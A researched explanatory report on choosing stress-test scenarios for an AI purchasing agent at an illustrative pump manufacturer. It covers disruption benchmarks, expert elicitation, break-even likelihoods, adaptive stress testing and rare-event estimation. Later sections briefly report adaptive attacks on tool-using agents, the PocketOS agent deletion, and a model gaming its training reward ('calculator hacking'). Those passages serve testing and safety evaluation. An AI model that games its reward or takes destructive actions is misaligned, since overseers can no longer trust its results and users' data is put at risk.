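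The simulation's setup favoured the new model, however. Gao and colleagues generated the failure probabilities at random and scaled them so that, on average, one of the nine suppliers was down, a rate they say is much higher than in reality. They also made two pairs of suppliers fail together nearly every time, so a plan designed for single failures was likely to do badly. The experiment shows how much ignoring joint failures can hurt a plan where they are common, but the new model's advantage would probably be smaller at realistic rates.

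Another of their comparisons is more encouraging for a company with little data. When they wrongly assumed in the model that failures were unrelated, average lost sales were still only 0.54 to 0.57. Most of the improvement seems to have come from allowing for several failures and unequal probabilities, and very little from knowing the correlations. This is one small example, but it suggests the manufacturer shouldn't delay its tests until it can estimate how closely two suppliers' failures are linked.

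The same study gives a reason not to choose scenarios by closure length alone. A faster recovery would have helped least at three of the four suppliers with the longest recovery times. It would have helped much more at a supplier that had a shorter recovery time and made three different components.

### Do tests of AI agents include supply disruptions?

Some of the best-known tests of agents in supply chains include no supply disruptions. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) used the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order or produce. Lead times are fixed. In the main test, customers want four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. In another version, demand is constant. No supplier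 closes, so shortages arise only from the players' orders.

The results are still useful for planning a disruption test, because they show how much an agent's costs can vary when nothing unusual happens. Over 30 identical games, agents running GPT-5 mini had an average cost of 3,927, a highest cost of 8,644, and a standard deviation of 45% of the average. If the purchasing agent's costs varied as much, a comparison of 30 runs with a factory closure and 30 without one would have a standard error of about 12% of the average cost. Testers could easily miss a 10% increase in costs caused by the closure. Newer models' costs may vary less, but testers need the undisrupted runs to find out.

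Long and colleagues also gave the agents a spending limit. With Qwen-3 4B, the limit reduced the average cost by 22% and the highest cost by 45%. They warn that too tight a limit may stop an agent from responding to a genuine supply shock, but their game has no such shock, so it can't test this. At the manufacturer, a limit that prevents panic buying could also block the emergency order to supplier A's backup.

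*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in five inventory settings, with uncertainty about demand, delivery times and the behaviour of supply-chain partners. Normal variation in delivery times differs from a disruption because the goods still arrive. One setting has both a regular supplier and a faster, more expensive one, so closing the regular supplier would be a simple way to add a disruption.

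*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) comes closer by including orders that may never arrive. It also found that language models can treat random noise as meaningful. In one comparison where demand varied randomly around a stable level, a standard inventory formula scored 0.78 and the language model scored 0.62. An agent that always assumes there is a disruption would do well in a test where every run contains one, which is another reason to include ordinary runs.

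Other recent papers do simulate supply disruptions, but they choose them in very different ways. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) puts an agent in charge of ordering for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs an online shop for a year. *From Topology to Trajectory* (Luo, 2026) simulates a semiconductor supply chain with six companies, and *CASCADE* (2026) studies how groups of software agents make new plans after a disruption.

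| Test | Supply disruptions | How the designers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Deb and Krishnan | Port congestion, customs holds, canal closures, failing suppliers, bad batches | Generated random histories, then sorted them by how many disruptions occur and overlap |
| Shi and colleagues | Price changes, withdrawn products, late shipments | Drew them at rates calibrated from a Chinese wholesale marketplace |
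| Luo | Export bans and manufacturing sanctions | Had a language model invent them |
| *CASCADE* | Loss of a supplier | Kept, for one analysis, only the 73 cases where recovery was possible |

Shi and colleagues have the best basis for estimating likelihood because they use marketplace data, but their disruptions are mild compared with those a manufacturer faces. Their simulated shop holds no stock and can sell another product when one is unavailable, whereas a pump factory that runs out of bearings can't use a different part. The best agent ended the year with 27.3% of the net assets that human participants achieved. That gap also reflects pricing, product choice and cash management, so it doesn't measure how well agents handle disruptions.

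The filter in *CASCADE* makes sense for comparing two kinds of recovery planning, since both had to be able to succeed. But it removes cases like supplier B, where no plan avoids the loss. An agent can still help in those cases, such as by telling the plant manager early that production will stop.

Deb and Krishnan's selection is the closest to what the manufacturer needs. They started with 200 simulated histories and kept 50, including 23 in which at least three disruptions or other shocks overlapped. They discarded histories in which a simple ordering rule that uses no warning signs cost nearly as much as a sophisticated policy. The logic is the same as for comparing the best response with no response, because testers learn little about an agent from a scenario in which good and bad decisions cost the same.

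Their sophisticated policy uses only the information available to the agent, except that it also uses the simulation's true probabilities, which the agent gets only as a description in words. This makes it a fairer standard than the best plan in hindsight. Simchi-Levi and colleagues show that hindsight can be unfair because the best way to ration stock may depend on how long a closure will last, which nobody knows on the first day.

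Four models from 2026 correctly named 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but they scored between −0.23 and 0.62 on a scale where the simple rule scores 0 and the sophisticated policy scores 1. Two of the four did worse than the simple rule, which ignores all the warnings. During long port congestion, every model ran out of stock in 34–43% of the weeks in which it had correctly identified a problem. The two lowest-scoring models ran out least often in such weeks, but their records suggest that they paid too much for protection. If the manufacturer judged its agent only by whether the production line kept running, it would pass an agent that flew in every part, even though air freight in the simulation costs $15 a unit and sea freight costs $4.

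The simulation omits shared causes, so the port, the canal and the suppliers change independently. Their disruptions overlap only by coincidence, although the selection makes overlaps more common. The length of each disruption is also random, as in *MerchantBench*, but the manufacturer could instead choose lengths from its table of recovery and survival times. For supplier A, it might run a 14-day closure with the backup available, the same closure with the backup flooded, and a 25-day closure that outlasts the stock even if the agent does everything right.

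## Can expert judgment supply a missing likelihood?

Besides ranking suppliers by potential loss, the pump manufacturer needs to judge which closures are likely enough to prepare for. A 30-day closure of supplier B would cost $1 million, but that factory has never closed, so the company has no record from which to estimate the likelihood. (All the company's figures are illustrative.) It can instead ask people who know the factory, the region or the industry. Expert elicitation is a structured way to do this. The structure matters because people in an ordinary meeting often adopt the opinion of whoever speaks first or sounds most certain.

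### How structured elicitation works

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer version with two rounds and a discussion between them. For supplier B, it would run like this:

1. The facilitators define the event precisely enough that everyone could later agree on whether it happened. "Supplier B has problems" is too vague. "Supplier B ships nothing for at least 30 days in a row, starting in 2027, for any reason" is clear.
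2. Each expert works alone and gives a lowest plausible likelihood, a highest plausible likelihood, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies within the range.
3. The experts see one another's answers and discuss the reasons for them.
4. Each expert privately revises the estimate.
5. The facilitators combine the revised estimates with a formula.

According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, asking for a range helps reduce overconfidence, and using a formula removes the need for consensus. Discussion is still useful because it can share evidence and expose misunderstandings. An insurance broker might know, when the others don't, that a flood closed the plant next door. The group might also discover that a buyer had counted late deliveries as closures, which would have distorted the result.

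Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the facilitators have to put the ranges on the same footing before comparing them. A simple way is to stretch each range in proportion. Suppose an expert's best guess is 0.4%, with a highest plausible value of 0.9% and 60% confidence in the range. At 90% confidence, the upper end becomes

0.4% + (0.9% − 0.4%) × 90/60 = 1.15%

The facilitators also have to decide how finely to divide the event. Experts may find it easier to judge a fire, a strike and a bankruptcy separately than a closure from any cause. But Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a detailed breakdown inevitably misses some possibilities that an expert judging the whole event might have allowed for. If the company adds up the likelihoods of only these three causes, it gives every unlisted cause a likelihood of zero.

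### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts end the second round with best guesses of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. Their average is 1.36%, their median is 0.5%, and their geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) is about 0.55%. With a cut-off of 1% a year, the closure qualifies for testing if the company uses the average, but not if it uses the median or geometric mean. The company should choose its formula before it sees the answers. Otherwise, a manager who wants to avoid the test can pick the median.

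All three formulas treat the experts as equally good. Cooke's performance weighting, also called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The facilitators ask each expert about quantities whose true values they know but the expert doesn't, such as how many of the company's suppliers delivered more than two weeks late in 2024. For each question, the expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

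An expert's weight is the product of two scores, calibration and information. Calibration measures whether the true answers fall inside the expert's ranges about as often as they should. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, because an expert could capture every true answer by giving very wide ranges. Experts with very poor calibration can get a weight of zero. Suppose one expert's 90% ranges contain nine of ten true answers, and another's contain only four. A well-calibrated expert would do as badly as the second about once in 7,000 attempts, so the second expert would have almost no influence.

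*Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* cites Cooke for the principle that expert judgments should be subject to the same empirical control as other data. The test questions need to resemble the real one, because someone who knows a lot about late deliveries may know little about factory fires, but such questions are hard to find.

### How accurate are the estimates?

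Groups that follow a structured protocol have a reasonably good record on questions whose answers researchers could check. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that the IDEA protocol helped groups predict accurately which research findings would replicate. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that the protocol performed well against prediction markets in early studies. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) also cites evidence that structured approaches improve judgments, and presents a case study from natural resource management. Some of this support comes from people who developed the protocol, so independent comparisons would be welcome.

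The case for asking a group seems stronger than the case for any particular procedure. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* notes that more confident individuals are no more accurate on average, so a company can't find its best forecaster by picking the most confident person.

None of this establishes that experts can tell a likelihood of 0.1% from one of 1%. If supplier B stays open next year, that is consistent with both estimates. The manufacturer could learn more by checking the estimates for all its suppliers together. If the experts give each of 200 suppliers a 1% chance of closing in a year, they predict about six closures in three years. If that estimate is right and closures are independent, the chance of seeing none is only about 1 in 400, so three years without a closure would suggest that the estimate was too high. The manufacturer would still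 not know whether the experts were right about supplier B.

### Expert estimates of AI risk

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues used these methods to model nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They built the models to estimate how these factors change when attackers use AI systems of different abilities.

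Human experts made those estimates for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten factors, each needing estimates for five levels of AI ability, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert per round. That took weeks or months, even though the researchers skipped factors whose probability was already at least 85% without AI.

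For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five simulated experts, each with an invented professional profile. They compared the simulated experts with human ones on the ransomware scenario. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined all the factors, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated ones.

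This doesn't show which group was right, because nobody knows the true figures, but it is a reason to be cautious about using a language model to estimate supplier closures. Good agreement on the steps of an attack is weak evidence that a model can estimate likelihoods near 1%, where a difference of one percentage point decides whether the company runs a test.

The human experts had difficulties too. One, apparently overlooking the baseline without AI, estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they arguably should. The correlation between disagreement and range width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

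Murray and colleagues' warning about tail events is especially relevant to stress tests. They ask experts about uncertainty around an average, but in some cases a few extreme events may account for much of that average. Suppose 99 closures out of 100 cost $100,000 each and the other costs $50 million. The average is $599,000, but an expert who pictures a typical closure will say something near $100,000. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately. They also advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

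*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, which covered society as a whole. It was a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks, run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts estimated severity only for the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

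The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments took no additional measures. With practical, cost-effective measures, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. The table shows their average estimates for four of the risks.

| Risk | Catastrophe within five years, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
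| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The first figure's 95% confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes only the uncertainty about the panel's average belief. Asking a thousand more experts would narrow the interval even if they all shared the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They also acknowledge that volunteers for such a study may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do.

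These studies concern deliberate misuse or harm to society, and none covers a failed price lookup or a closed factory. The manufacturer can copy their procedures, but their numbers don't apply to its list of disruptions. The manufacturer does have some advantages, because its questions are narrower and many factories have closed in the past, even if supplier B's has not.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed what such studies still lack. Few people understand both AI and the field at risk. Experienced forecasters might partly replace them, but it is unclear how well forecasters would do on technical questions. Simulated experts are cheap, but using an AI model to estimate the risks of AI models is circular, and an error shared by such models could affect every simulated expert.

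Another problem is that most risk models treat their factors as independent. Asking experts about every possible relationship soon becomes impractical, because five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. Jackson and colleagues see this as an argument for simpler models. It is also another reason for the manufacturer to estimate directly how often a port closure coincides with stale stock data.

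### Selecting with a range

A likelihood threshold also works with a range. The simplest rule, similar to the NRC's treatment of uncertain estimates, is to include a scenario if the upper end of its range is above the threshold. If experts put the chance of supplier B closing at between 0.01% and 2% a year, the scenario passes a 1% threshold, even though the lower end of the range is only a hundredth of that.

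Using the upper end makes sense because an unnecessary test may waste a few hundred dollars, while leaving out a necessary one may mean that the company discovers a weakness through a $1 million loss.

A drawback of this rule is that more scenarios pass when the experts know less. An expert who answers "anywhere from 0% to 100%" every time puts every scenario on the list. The company can limit this by requiring the same confidence level for all ranges and a written reason for each upper end, such as "a flood like the one in 2019 would reach the loading bay" rather than "you never know".

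It also helps to mark which scenarios pass across their whole likelihood range and which pass only at the top of it. If the budget can't cover testing them all, the first group should normally take priority when the losses are similar. More research might settle whether a scenario in the second group passes, and a call to the supplier's insurer could cost less than a test.

### The break-even likelihood

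Often the company doesn't need the likelihood itself, only whether it is high enough to change a decision. Suppose that extra stock of supplier B's part would cost $10,000 a year and prevent the whole $1 million loss from a closure. If the likelihood of a closure is p, the stock saves p × $1,000,000 a year on average. It pays for itself when

p × $1,000,000 > $10,000

p > 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 1%

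The break-even likelihood is 1% a year, so the company can ask experts whether a figure above or below that is more credible, instead of asking for an exact number. People who can't choose between 3% and 8% can still agree that the stock is worth buying, because both are above 1%. But the break-even likelihood depends on the size of the loss. If a closure might cost anything from $500,000 to $2 million, the break-even likelihood lies between 0.5% and 2%.

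"Which side is more credible" can also give the wrong answer when the possibilities are lopsided. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that the likelihood is 0.1% and a 40% chance that it is 5%, depending on whether a rumour about the supplier's debts is true. The lower side is more credible, but the average is

0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 5% = 2.06%

At that likelihood, the stock is worth twice its cost. Facilitators should therefore also ask experts how far wrong their estimates could be.

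The same calculation works for a test. For a closure of supplier A, the avoidable loss is $600,000. Suppose that the agent would mishandle 30% of such closures, and that a test costing $900, including staff time, would lead to a fix that lasts a year. Then

break-even likelihood = $900 / (0.30 × $600,000) = 0.5% a year

Once the company has built the scenario and automated the scoring, another 20 runs cost $9. If a new model is just as likely to fail, the break-even likelihood for repeating the test on it is 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. Experts who disagree by a factor of ten about the likelihood for supplier A could easily agree that it is above 1 in 20,000. The exact likelihood matters little when repeating a test costs far less than the failure it could catch.

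### Rules that use only the ends of the range

Experts sometimes give a range but won't say that any part of it is more credible than another. Decision-makers can still use either of two rules. The worst-case rule is to choose the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. The minimax-regret rule is to work out how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice in hindsight, and choose the option with the smallest gap.

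They can disagree. Suppose the extra stock costs $15,000 instead of $10,000, and the likelihood is between 0.01% and 2%. The costs below are yearly averages.

| Option | Cost if the likelihood is 0.01% | Cost if it is 2% | Highest cost | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the stock | $15,000 | $15,000 | **$15,000** | $14,900 |
| Do without | $100 | $20,000 | $20,000 | **$5,000** |

The worst-case rule favours buying the stock, because $15,000 is less than $20,000. Minimax regret favours doing without it, because buying leaves the company $14,900 worse off than doing without if the likelihood is really 0.01%, while doing without leaves it only $5,000 worse off than buying if the likelihood is really 2%.

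For a choice like this one, minimax regret reduces to a simple test. If the range runs from p₁ to p₂, the loss is L and the safeguard costs c, then buying has the smaller regret when

c − p₁L < p₂L − c

c / L < (p₁ + p₂) / 2

The company should buy the stock if the midpoint of the range is above the break-even likelihood. The midpoint here is 1.005%, so the stock is barely worth buying at $10,000, where the break-even likelihood is 1%, and not worth buying at $15,000, where it is 1.5%.

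Both rules are sensitive to the upper end of the range, which is usually the number the experts are least sure about. If one expert persuades the others to raise it from 2% to 4%, the midpoint doubles and minimax regret also leads to the $15,000 stock. Adding a third option can also change how minimax regret ranks the first two, even if the company doesn't choose the new one. The worst-case rule is easier to explain, but it doesn't account for the cost of a safeguard when nothing goes wrong. It makes most sense for losses the company couldn't survive.

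### Is a rough number better than none?

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that people who refuse to give a number still act on one. If the manufacturer aims to minimise its average costs and declines the $10,000 stock, it is acting as if the likelihood of a closure were below 1%. Writing the number down lets others challenge it. Murray and colleagues argue that published figures let experts find exactly where they disagree. In their methodology paper, they add that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas a prediction of ten times more damage can clearly be proved wrong.

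Sceptics reply that a number can look much more reliable than the evidence behind it. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that detailed models built on sparse data have this problem, because small changes in poorly supported assumptions can reverse their conclusions. The problem is most serious under deep uncertainty, when experts disagree about how the harm could happen as well as how likely it is. Averaging the experts' estimates will not help if none of them has thought of the relevant cause. For catastrophic AI risks, there are also no past outcomes to check the estimates against.

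The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the kind of estimate needed depends largely on its purpose. Jackson and colleagues suggest that rough or directional estimates may be enough for setting priorities, while enforcing a safety threshold may require cautious upper bounds. They also point out that two models can produce different estimates of expected damage and still rank the available safeguards in the same order.

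The supporters have the better case on choosing tests. A likelihood that is wrong by a factor of three will put some scenarios in the wrong order, but the upper-end rule catches many of the important ones, and an unnecessary test does little harm. The sceptics are right about safety claims. It would be more honest for the manufacturer to tell its insurer that the chance of a closure is "probably between 0.1% and 5%" than to say it is 0.55%. The second decimal place in 0.55% would come from the formula the manufacturer chose, and the average of the same five answers would be more than twice as high.

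### What the EU asks AI developers to estimate

Developers of the most advanced AI models already face this question. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers models with "systemic risk", such as large-scale harm from cyberattacks, biological weapons or losing control of an AI system. The chapter places no duties on a manufacturer that only uses an agent to buy parts.

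Under Measure 2.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories will "develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each risk they identify. Companies choose the number of scenarios and their level of detail, as long as they are appropriate. Under Measure 3.4, signatories will also "estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk", so they can't leave out the probability even if nobody has data on it.

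The chapter doesn't settle the dispute over numbers, however. Estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and the examples range from a one-word score such as "moderate" to a matrix with percentages and amounts in euros. Signatories also have to use "at least state-of-the-art" estimation methods, but Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what those are. Two developers could therefore assess the same risk, one with a word and the other with a probability distribution, and both could say they had followed the measure.

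The probability also doesn't have to determine whether a developer may release a model. Under Measure 4.1, developers normally sort risks into tiers defined by what the model can do, and they may add risk estimates to those definitions. They must consider the estimates when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and they must include a safety margin for uncertainty. One of the uncertainties listed in the measure is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which nobody has yet been able to measure for catastrophic risks.

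## How can tests find severe scenarios that nobody listed?

All the methods so far start from a list of scenarios and then cut it, rank it or attach likelihoods to it, so a scenario that nobody listed never gets a score, however severe it is. For example, the pump manufacturer's eight disruptions don't include a credential mismatch, the problem that set off the PocketOS deletion. To find unlisted scenarios, testers can use a program to search a simulator, audit large samples of ordinary work, or let people try to break the agent.

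### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm chooses the disturbances. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. At each step of a simulated flight, the algorithm picks a disturbance, such as a sudden turn by one of the aircraft, and receives a reward. Over thousands of simulations it learns which choices earn the most. The reward is

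R_E, if the simulation ends in a failure

−d, if it ends without one

log p(x | s), at every earlier step

Here p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x when the simulation is in state s. R_E is a fixed bonus, and d is the miss distance, which measures how close the simulation came to failing and lets the algorithm learn from near misses. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the path with the highest total reward is the most likely path to failure. In effect, this is a reverse stress test that searches a simulator instead of solving a formula.

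Suppose the manufacturer simulates several weeks of its purchasing. The scoring gives a bonus of 100 for a stopped production line and defines miss distance as the days of stock left. Each week, the port has a 1 in 2,500 chance of a long closure, the stock feed has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking, and each of three suppliers has a 1 in 5,000 chance of closing. (All the company's figures are illustrative.)

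| Simulated path | Log-likelihood | Ending | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock feed breaks | −2.3 | Four days of stock left | −6.3 |
| Port closes and stock feed breaks | −10.1 | Line stops | 89.9 |
| All three suppliers close | −25.6 | Line stops | 74.4 |

The search ranks the second path highest. It ranks the third above the first because any failure scores higher than a near miss. Without the likelihood term, the second and third paths would score the same. Lee and colleagues explain that a search can nearly always reach some failure, since an oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment. The likelihood term steers the search away from such cases when a more ordinary failure exists.

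### What the search found in aviation and driving

Lee and colleagues defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their search found these near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random sampling found none in two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

In some of the three-aircraft cases, the system issued the same climb-rate instruction to all three aircraft, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this weakness, but the search found it without guidance on where to look.

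The 18% is not a failure rate for ACAS X, because the researchers started from situations likely to lead to a near collision and the algorithm then searched for ways to cause one. The other 82 encounters are inconclusive, because the search may have missed a failure. The ranking by likelihood also depends on the model of disturbances. Lee and colleagues believe their model made sudden, aggressive manoeuvres look too likely, because it left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots earlier.

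A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for disturbances that make one fail but not the other. In 2,700 encounters, the researchers found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near collision and 39 on which only its predecessor did. A company about to replace its agent's model could use the same approach to find scenarios that the old model handles and the new one doesn't.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They replaced the likelihood with the Mahalanobis distance, which penalized unusual pedestrian movements and sensor errors. The search found collisions that happened because the driving program ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road.

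### Searching for failures in language models and agents

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applies adaptive stress testing to language models that make decisions in simulated driving, moon landing and robot navigation. In the driving task, the search can remove a sensor, add noise, reorder the details in the prompt or change the instructions, which gives 240 possible settings for each situation. Testing every setting five times in 20 situations would take 24,000 model responses, so the search tries only the promising settings.

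The researchers' reward measures how much worse or less consistent the model's decisions become. It has no likelihood term, so it treats the loss of any sensor as equally likely. The researchers note that the reward could penalise failures of more dependable sensors. Without that change, the search finds the settings that disturb the model most, even if the model is unlikely to encounter them.

More recent searches test agents that use tools. In *CART* (2026), replaying a fixed list of attacks on agents revealed almost no failures, while a search that adapted to each model's responses found substantial failure rates in every model tested. *CART* describes its results as a "prioritised vulnerability map rather than an estimate of real-world prevalence", because the search is designed to run more tests where it finds failures.

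A search can also return the same weakness many times. *ProbeLLM* splits its search budget between looking for new kinds of failure and studying those already found. *ProbeAgent* (2026) groups agents' failures by cause.

All these searches can find only what the simulator can produce. If the manufacturer's simulator includes port closures and stale data, a search may discover that a fourteen-day closure is harmless unless the feed breaks on day three. It can't discover that a supplier might change what a quantity means unless someone has built that in. Automated search is therefore good at finding unlisted combinations, timings and durations of known disruptions, but much weaker at finding new kinds of disruption.

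### Importance sampling

A search that causes failures on purpose can't tell testers how often they would happen in practice. Importance sampling can, under certain conditions. Testers make rare faults more common than they really are, then give each result a weight that corrects for the change:

weight = true probability / test probability

Suppose that at most one fault can occur in a purchasing task, and that it occurs in 0.1% of real tasks. The testers inject it in 20% of their runs. Of 1,000 runs, 200 contain the fault, and the agent fails in 40 of those. Each of these failures has a weight of

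0.001 / 0.20 = 0.005

so the estimated rate of fault-caused failure is

40 × 0.005 / 1,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

With 10,000 tasks a year, the company should expect about two such failures. The standard error of the failure rate is about 0.003 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the agent would have completed all 40 tasks without the fault. If the testers had left the fault at its natural rate, they would have needed about 200,000 runs to see 40 failures, which would have cost $90,000 instead of $450.

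The correction requires the fault's true rate, which the company may not know. If that rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.002% to 0.2%. More test runs wouldn't narrow that range, so the testers should report that the agent fails in 20% of runs with the fault and let each user multiply this by their own estimate of the fault's likelihood.

The weights also become unstable when a run can contain several faults. Suppose a task makes ten tool calls, and each fails with a probability of 0.1% in real use and 20% in tests. A run without any fault then has a weight of about 9.2, while a run with two faults has a weight of about 0.00015. Only 11% of test runs would be free of faults, compared with 99% of real tasks, so most of the testing would go to situations that rarely occur.

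The opposite mistake is to test an important failure too rarely. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can produce extremely large weights and make the estimate collapse. If a fault occurs in 1% of real tasks but only 0.01% of test runs, each failure it causes has a weight of 100, and a single one can dominate the result. If testers never inject a fault, such as one nobody listed, the estimate looks precise but leaves out every failure that fault would have caused.

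### When the true probabilities are known

A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it might produce, so testers can sometimes calculate the true probability of an output directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered versions, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

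This requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model from a provider usually doesn't have. It also covers only the model's own randomness, because the model's probabilities don't measure how often outside events happen, such as a port closing.

Testers can also approach a rare failure in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a method that the manufacturer could adapt as follows:

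1. Simulate 200 months with disturbances at their estimated natural rates.
2. Keep the 20 months that end with the least stock.
3. Make random changes to those months, following the disturbances' probabilities, to produce 200 months that are at least as bad.
4. Repeat the selection until many of the months contain a stopped production line.

Each selection keeps a tenth of the months. If the line stops in 60 of the 200 months after three selections, the estimated probability of a stoppage is

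0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × (60 / 200) = 0.0003

That takes 800 simulated months. In 800 months of ordinary sampling, the company would expect to see no stoppage at all.

Eshra and colleagues used the method to study excessively long or repetitive answers, and needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate a probability. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on prompts drawn from an artificial distribution. They caution that the results are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often users would see such answers. The accuracy of the manufacturer's result would likewise depend on how realistic the disturbance rates in its simulator are.

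### Extrapolating from small samples

Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of practical size, so a model can look much safer than it is. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to the model Llama 3.1 8B. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when asked once, but when asked each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before they occur. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single response shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases. They convert each probability p into a score:

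score = −log(−log p)

Above a certain level, they assume that the score reached by only one query in n follows a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the manufacturer measures how often its agent places a duplicate order in each of many simulated situations. The first two rows below come from its tests, and the other two come from extending the line.

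| Situations | Chance of a duplicate order in the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 13% |

The method assumes the extreme scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three types of tail that statistical theory allows under fairly general conditions. It also assumes the test contains enough extreme cases to show the pattern. With only ten points to fit, a few unusual queries can shift the forecast.

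Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on up to 1,000 times as many queries as they used to fit them. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests, where they predicted the worst query, 72% of the forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

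The method's most important assumption for stress tests is that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. If none of the manufacturer's 1,000 situations includes a closed port, the forecast for 100,000 situations applies only while the port stays open. The method can forecast a rare response to familiar conditions, but not the effect of a new disruption. It also needs a named behaviour to measure, so the company can forecast duplicate orders only if it has already thought of them.

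### Auditing ordinary work

Testers can look for behaviours that nobody listed by giving the agent realistic work and reading the results. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. An automated auditor then looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. A retrospective test on GPT-5.1 showed that the audit would have found "calculator hacking", a new way of gaming the training reward, before the model's release.

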